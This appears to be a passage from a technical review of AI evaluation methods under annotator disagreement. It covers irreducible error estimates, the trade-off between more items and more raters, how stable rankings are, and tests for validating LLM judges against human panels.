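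Inoshita compared several methods of estimating the lowest possible error rate on GoEmotions, a dataset with about three annotators per text. With the emotions merged into seven classes, a typical classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time. Taking the observed labels at face value gave an estimate of 25.8%. Correcting for small samples gave 39.1%, which is higher than the classifier's actual error rate.

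Inoshita then estimated what share of the classifier's errors no model could avoid, using some of each text's annotators to estimate the unavoidable error and the rest to score the classifier. The share ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on the method, so the same classifier could appear to have plenty of room for improvement or none. A share above 1 is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a sign of a faulty estimate rather than superhuman performance. The most cautious assumptions supported only the claim that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

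In similar analyses of irony and offensiveness, irony at first seemed harder to predict, but after Inoshita removed the estimated annotator noise, the lowest error was nearly the same for irony (13.9%) and offensiveness (13.7%). Like MACE, the noise model could treat a consistent minority view as noise. More labels per item would make the estimates more precise. The estimates differed by about 10 percentage points for GoEmotions with four broad classes, but by only about 5 for BRIGHTER, an emotion dataset with around eight labels per text.

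### Many items or many raters

A developer with a fixed budget can collect a few ratings on many items or many ratings on a few items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this to reviewing a restaurant by having 1,000 people try one meal each or having 20 people each try the same 50 meals. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) examines which approach more reliably identifies the better of two models. It uses N for the number of items and K for the number of ratings per item, so the total number of ratings is N × K.

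They used a simulator in which the better model is known in advance. For each item, the simulator draws a set of probabilities for how people would label it, then draws K human ratings from those probabilities. Model A answers K times using the same probabilities, so it imitates people perfectly. Model B's probabilities contain some noise:

B's probabilities = (1 − ε) × people's probabilities + ε × random probabilities

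Suppose 70% of people would call a comment toxic, ε is 0.3 and the random probability of "toxic" is 10%. Model B then labels the comment toxic with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 52%. The simulator scores both models against the human ratings and repeats the process 1,000 times. It also simulates two equally good models to estimate how large a gap in scores could arise by chance. A budget is sufficient if A's advantage is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05).

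Pandita and colleagues fitted the simulator to five sets of labels: the toxicity of social media comments, the safety of the chatbot conversations in DICES-350, offensiveness as judged by people in 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about job-related tweets. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item, and scored the models in four ways, two of which appear in the table. Accuracy compares a model's most common answer with the most common human answer. Total variation is the Manhattan distance between the model's distribution of answers and people's. The table gives the smallest sufficient total at ε = 0.3 and, in brackets, the number of ratings per item that worked best at that total. The last column divides one by the other.

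| Labels | Classes | Accuracy | Total variation | Items implied for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 8 |
| DICES-350 | 3 | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 6 |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 7 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 5 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 6 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 12 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 1 |

For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total. Across the four scoring methods and five datasets, more than ten ratings per item worked best in 13 of the 20 cases. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. But the best number depended heavily on how the models were scored. Many raters per item always worked best with total variation, while one or two worked best with accuracy on four of the five datasets.

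The toxic comment shows how collecting many answers can hide a difference between models. With one answer each, model A matches a person's label 58% of the time and model B 51% of the time. With very many answers each, the most common answer is "toxic" for people, A and B, so both models score 100%. Total variation still measures the gap between B, which answers "toxic" 52% of the time, and people, who do so 70% of the time. In one simulation based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings in total, A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rating per item and only 41% of the time with 100.

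The very small numbers of items in the last column call for caution, since eight comments are too few for choosing a real model. They are enough in the simulator because B has the same proportion of noise on every item, whereas a real model might handle insults well and misjudge sarcasm. For the job tweets, the fitted probabilities are also almost identical across tweets, so a single simulated tweet can represent all of them. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other kinds of noise or check their results on newly collected data.

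The best number of ratings per item also depends on what the developer wants to know. When total variation was the metric, more raters usually made it easier to tell which model was better, but estimates of the size of the difference were most precise with one to eight ratings per item.

### Smaller differences and repeat raters

A total of 1,000 ratings is enough only when the models differ substantially. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common ways of scoring. According to Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, that study treated the labels in seven datasets as numerical scores. When models were compared on average error over 1,000 items, reaching significance took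 at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. The totals of 1,000 and 25,000 are not directly comparable, because the two simulators define the gap between models differently. In general, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as much data.

These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person, but most annotators rate many items. Suppose raters differ in how often they call comments toxic, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the same five people label the whole test, their average rate will typically differ from the population's by about 4.5 points, however many comments they label.

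Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real ratings. In the toxicity data, the same people had labelled each batch of 20 comments. Distinguishing two models by accuracy took 500 ratings when the researchers ignored this and 2,500 when they kept the batches together. On DICES-350, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the researchers compared label distributions and kept track of individual raters. When the models differed less, even 50,000 ratings on DICES-350 were not enough to distinguish them by accuracy.

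The researchers had to simulate large panels by drawing the same raters repeatedly, so the exact totals are uncertain. The direction of the effect is clear, because one person's ratings all reflect that person's habits. A developer who can choose should therefore spread the ratings over more people as well as more items.

### Applying the results to preferences

All of these studies used class labels or scores, and their results only partly apply to chatbot comparisons. The simulator could handle pairwise preferences, which are formally class labels. But developers who compare two chatbots usually want to measure a win rate, the share of judgements in which annotators prefer one chatbot's answer to the other's, rather than match a distribution of human labels.

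For a win rate, more prompts are always better than more annotators per prompt if each judgement costs the same and the annotators judge independently. Let V be the variance between prompts in the share of people who prefer chatbot A, and let W be the average variance of a single vote on a given prompt. Then

variance of the win rate = V / N + W / (N × K) = (K × V + W) / (N × K)

When the total number of judgements is fixed, the variance of the estimated win rate rises with the number of judgements per prompt. Suppose system A's true win rate against another system is 55%, and the share of annotators who prefer it varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 1,000 judgements, the standard error is 1.6 points if they cover 1,000 prompts once each, and 2.5 points if they cover 100 prompts ten times each. A test with ten judgements per prompt could easily miss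 A's advantage.

A developer who wants to know which prompts divide people needs many annotators per prompt. Even with ten, the standard error for an evenly split prompt is 16 percentage points. Korn and Welty's advice to choose the number of raters according to the measure therefore applies to preferences, but their figure of more than ten raters per item does not apply to an ordinary win rate.

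### Rankings that change with the annotators

The choice of annotators can also change the labels that systems are scored against, as it changed some harm verdicts in Ghafouri and colleagues' simulated panels. If two systems have similar scores, a few such changes can reverse their ranking.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make rankings less sensitive to which annotators took part. The method estimates the probability that an answer belongs to each quality level, as Dawid and Skene's method does for classes, but gives the answer partial credit instead of choosing one level. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 20% chance of being wrong earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 points. A system's score is the average credit its answers earn.

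They tested the method on human preferences between six chatbots' answers to questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. They repeatedly left out some of the 65 annotators and measured how much each chatbot's rank moved. The standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.259 places with majority vote, 0.223 with Dawid and Skene's method and 0.197 with partial credit. With all the annotators included, partial credit raised one chatbot's score from 0.478 to 0.622, but no chatbot changed rank.

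The gain is therefore small, even on data where annotators often disagreed. On two other datasets, each with only two systems to rank, every method gave perfectly stable rankings. On a fourth dataset, which had two annotators and 39 medical summaries, partial credit gave slightly less stable rankings than majority vote (0.587 places against 0.503).

Bonagiri and colleagues applied their method to MT-Bench by treating a win as a correct answer, a tie as partly correct and a loss as incorrect. But an answer can beat a weak rival and lose to a strong one, so it can receive different labels even when annotators agree. A method can also make rankings more stable without making them more valid, for example by giving less weight to people who dissent. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that their method could obscure minority views.

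Rankings may also depend on whether a test includes disputed questions. In *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025), models from two families answered five questions about 300 TikTok posts that the platform had removed. The largest Qwen model had the best scores in its family on whether a post was political and whether it was about the state of Saxony, two questions on which annotators largely agreed. A model about a tenth of its size came closer to the annotators' distribution of answers on whether a post was intolerant, a disputed question with an alpha of only 0.48. But the largest Qwen model was best again on two other disputed questions, whether a post was entertaining and whether it was thought-provoking.

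Ruiz and colleagues used different measures for the agreed and disputed questions, so the change in order could come from the measures, the subjects or the disagreement itself. Scoring every question both ways would help separate these explanations.

### Replacing an annotator with a language model

Many developers now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human annotator. They usually check the judge by how often it matches the majority of annotators, although individual annotators would not match the majority every time either. Omar and colleagues' test, ALTRA-TEST, instead measures what happens to agreement when the judge takes one annotator's place. It involves five steps:

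1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human judgements for each.
2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the three human judgements.
3. Replace one human judgement per item with the LLM judge's and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the first alpha from the second and add a margin for the loss the developer will accept.
5. Repeat the process, 300 times in their experiments. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

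By default, the margin is

largest acceptable loss = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

To pass the test, a judge that replaces an annotator may lower alpha by at most 0.04 if human alpha is 0.60, and by at most 0.013 if it is 0.87. Developers can use the test without knowing who gave each judgement, even when different people labelled different items. In simulations with known correct labels, 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human annotators passed with 100 items.

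Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models as judges on the 20 datasets whose agreement rates they had measured. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%) when prompted to reason before answering, and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompting method for the dataset. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because a judge with several attempts has more chances to pass by luck.

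The result depended mainly on the dataset. All 11 judges tested on the restaurant reviews in CEBaB passed, and none passed on loneliness, persuasion, hate speech severity or image captions. For loneliness, alpha among the human annotators was 0.90, but adding a judge lowered it to 0.61 or less. In 49 of the 71 passes, the judge raised agreement. This can happen when a judge makes fewer mistakes than people do, but also when it reliably gives the majority's opinion where people differ.

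The original labels of the CIFAR-10H photographs can be used to measure the accuracy of both judges and annotators. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when a correct answer exists, but the test cannot detect mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators.

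One test of an AI judge is to replace a member of a human panel with it and check whether agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, falls. Passing this test means little when the people barely agree with each other. Suppose the judge joins a panel of three and answers at random, using each rating as often as people do. Two of the panel's three pairs then agree only by chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its former value. If alpha was already close to zero, that drop is small, and the random judge could pass.

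| Human alpha | Alpha with a random judge | Loss | Largest acceptable loss | Result with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 | Fails |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 | Fails |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.095 | Passes |

In simulations, random judges never passed the test when human alpha was above 0.1, but some passed when it was lower. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Four of their five datasets of pairwise preferences fall below that threshold, so a pass on those four would be weak evidence that the judge had learned what people prefer.

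A judge can also pass overall while matching some groups poorly. On DICES-350, four judges passed when the panels came from all annotators. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately within 13 demographic groups, only one judge passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. But alpha among the human annotators was below 0.2 in some groups, so even passing in every group is not strong evidence. The researchers offer a stricter version of the test for developers who want to preserve differences between annotators, which also fails a judge for raising agreement too much.

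### When more than one rating is acceptable

ALTRA-TEST uses one rating per person, but some people may consider several acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They argue that validating a judge involves choosing how to ask people for ratings, how to combine them, and how to measure the judge's agreement with them. If a task has more than one correct rating, these choices can change which judge a developer selects and what they conclude about the system under test.

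Asking annotators for a single rating can favour the worse judge. Suppose annotators check 100 chatbot replies for harm. Fifty replies have one clearly correct rating. For the other 50, every annotator considers both "harmful" and "harmless" defensible but chooses "harmless" when allowed only one answer. Judge X gets ten of the clear replies wrong and rates all the ambiguous ones harmless. Judge Y gets every clear reply right and rates half of the ambiguous ones harmful. Judge X matches 90 of the annotators' single ratings and Judge Y matches 75, even though all of Y's ratings are defensible.

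| How people gave their ratings | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per reply | 90% | 75% |
| Every rating they considered acceptable | 90% | 100% |

With one rating per reply, the developer would choose judge X, although it is the only judge that gave an indefensible rating. The annotators' unanimity would also hide the problem, because it would look like certainty. For this reason, Guerdan and colleagues emphasise that the way people are asked matters. Letting annotators mark every acceptable rating, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did for inference, would show that both judges' ratings of the ambiguous replies were defensible.

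This remedy does not cover every kind of disagreement. If half of the annotators accept only "harmful" and the other half only "harmless", the developer still has to decide whose standard the judge should follow.

### Judges that pick a winner when people are divided

Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges consistently picked a winner between two chatbot answers even when annotators disagreed about which was better. This matters most when a developer has deliberately chosen a cautious policy, such as having the model refuse a request if some users would want a refusal, or ask for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous. They found that the judges unduly penalised models for both behaviours.

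Using a judge that doesn't reflect disagreement among people can substantially change a benchmark score. Suppose a chatbot is as good as its rival on 90 prompts, but asks for clarification on ten ambiguous ones that the rival answers directly. If people are evenly divided on those ten, the chatbot's win rate should be 50%. A judge that always prefers a direct answer would give it 45%, and the developer might conclude that the chatbot was worse.

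Zhang and colleagues propose identifying prompts on which people disagree and removing them from benchmarks that use LLM judges. When they applied their method to an existing benchmark, they found cases where the judge had penalised a system for refusing an unsafe request or for asking what the user meant. Removing such prompts makes an overall win rate fairer, but the benchmark no longer tests how a model handles them. To test that, a developer would need a separate test with a written policy on when the model should refuse or ask for clarification.
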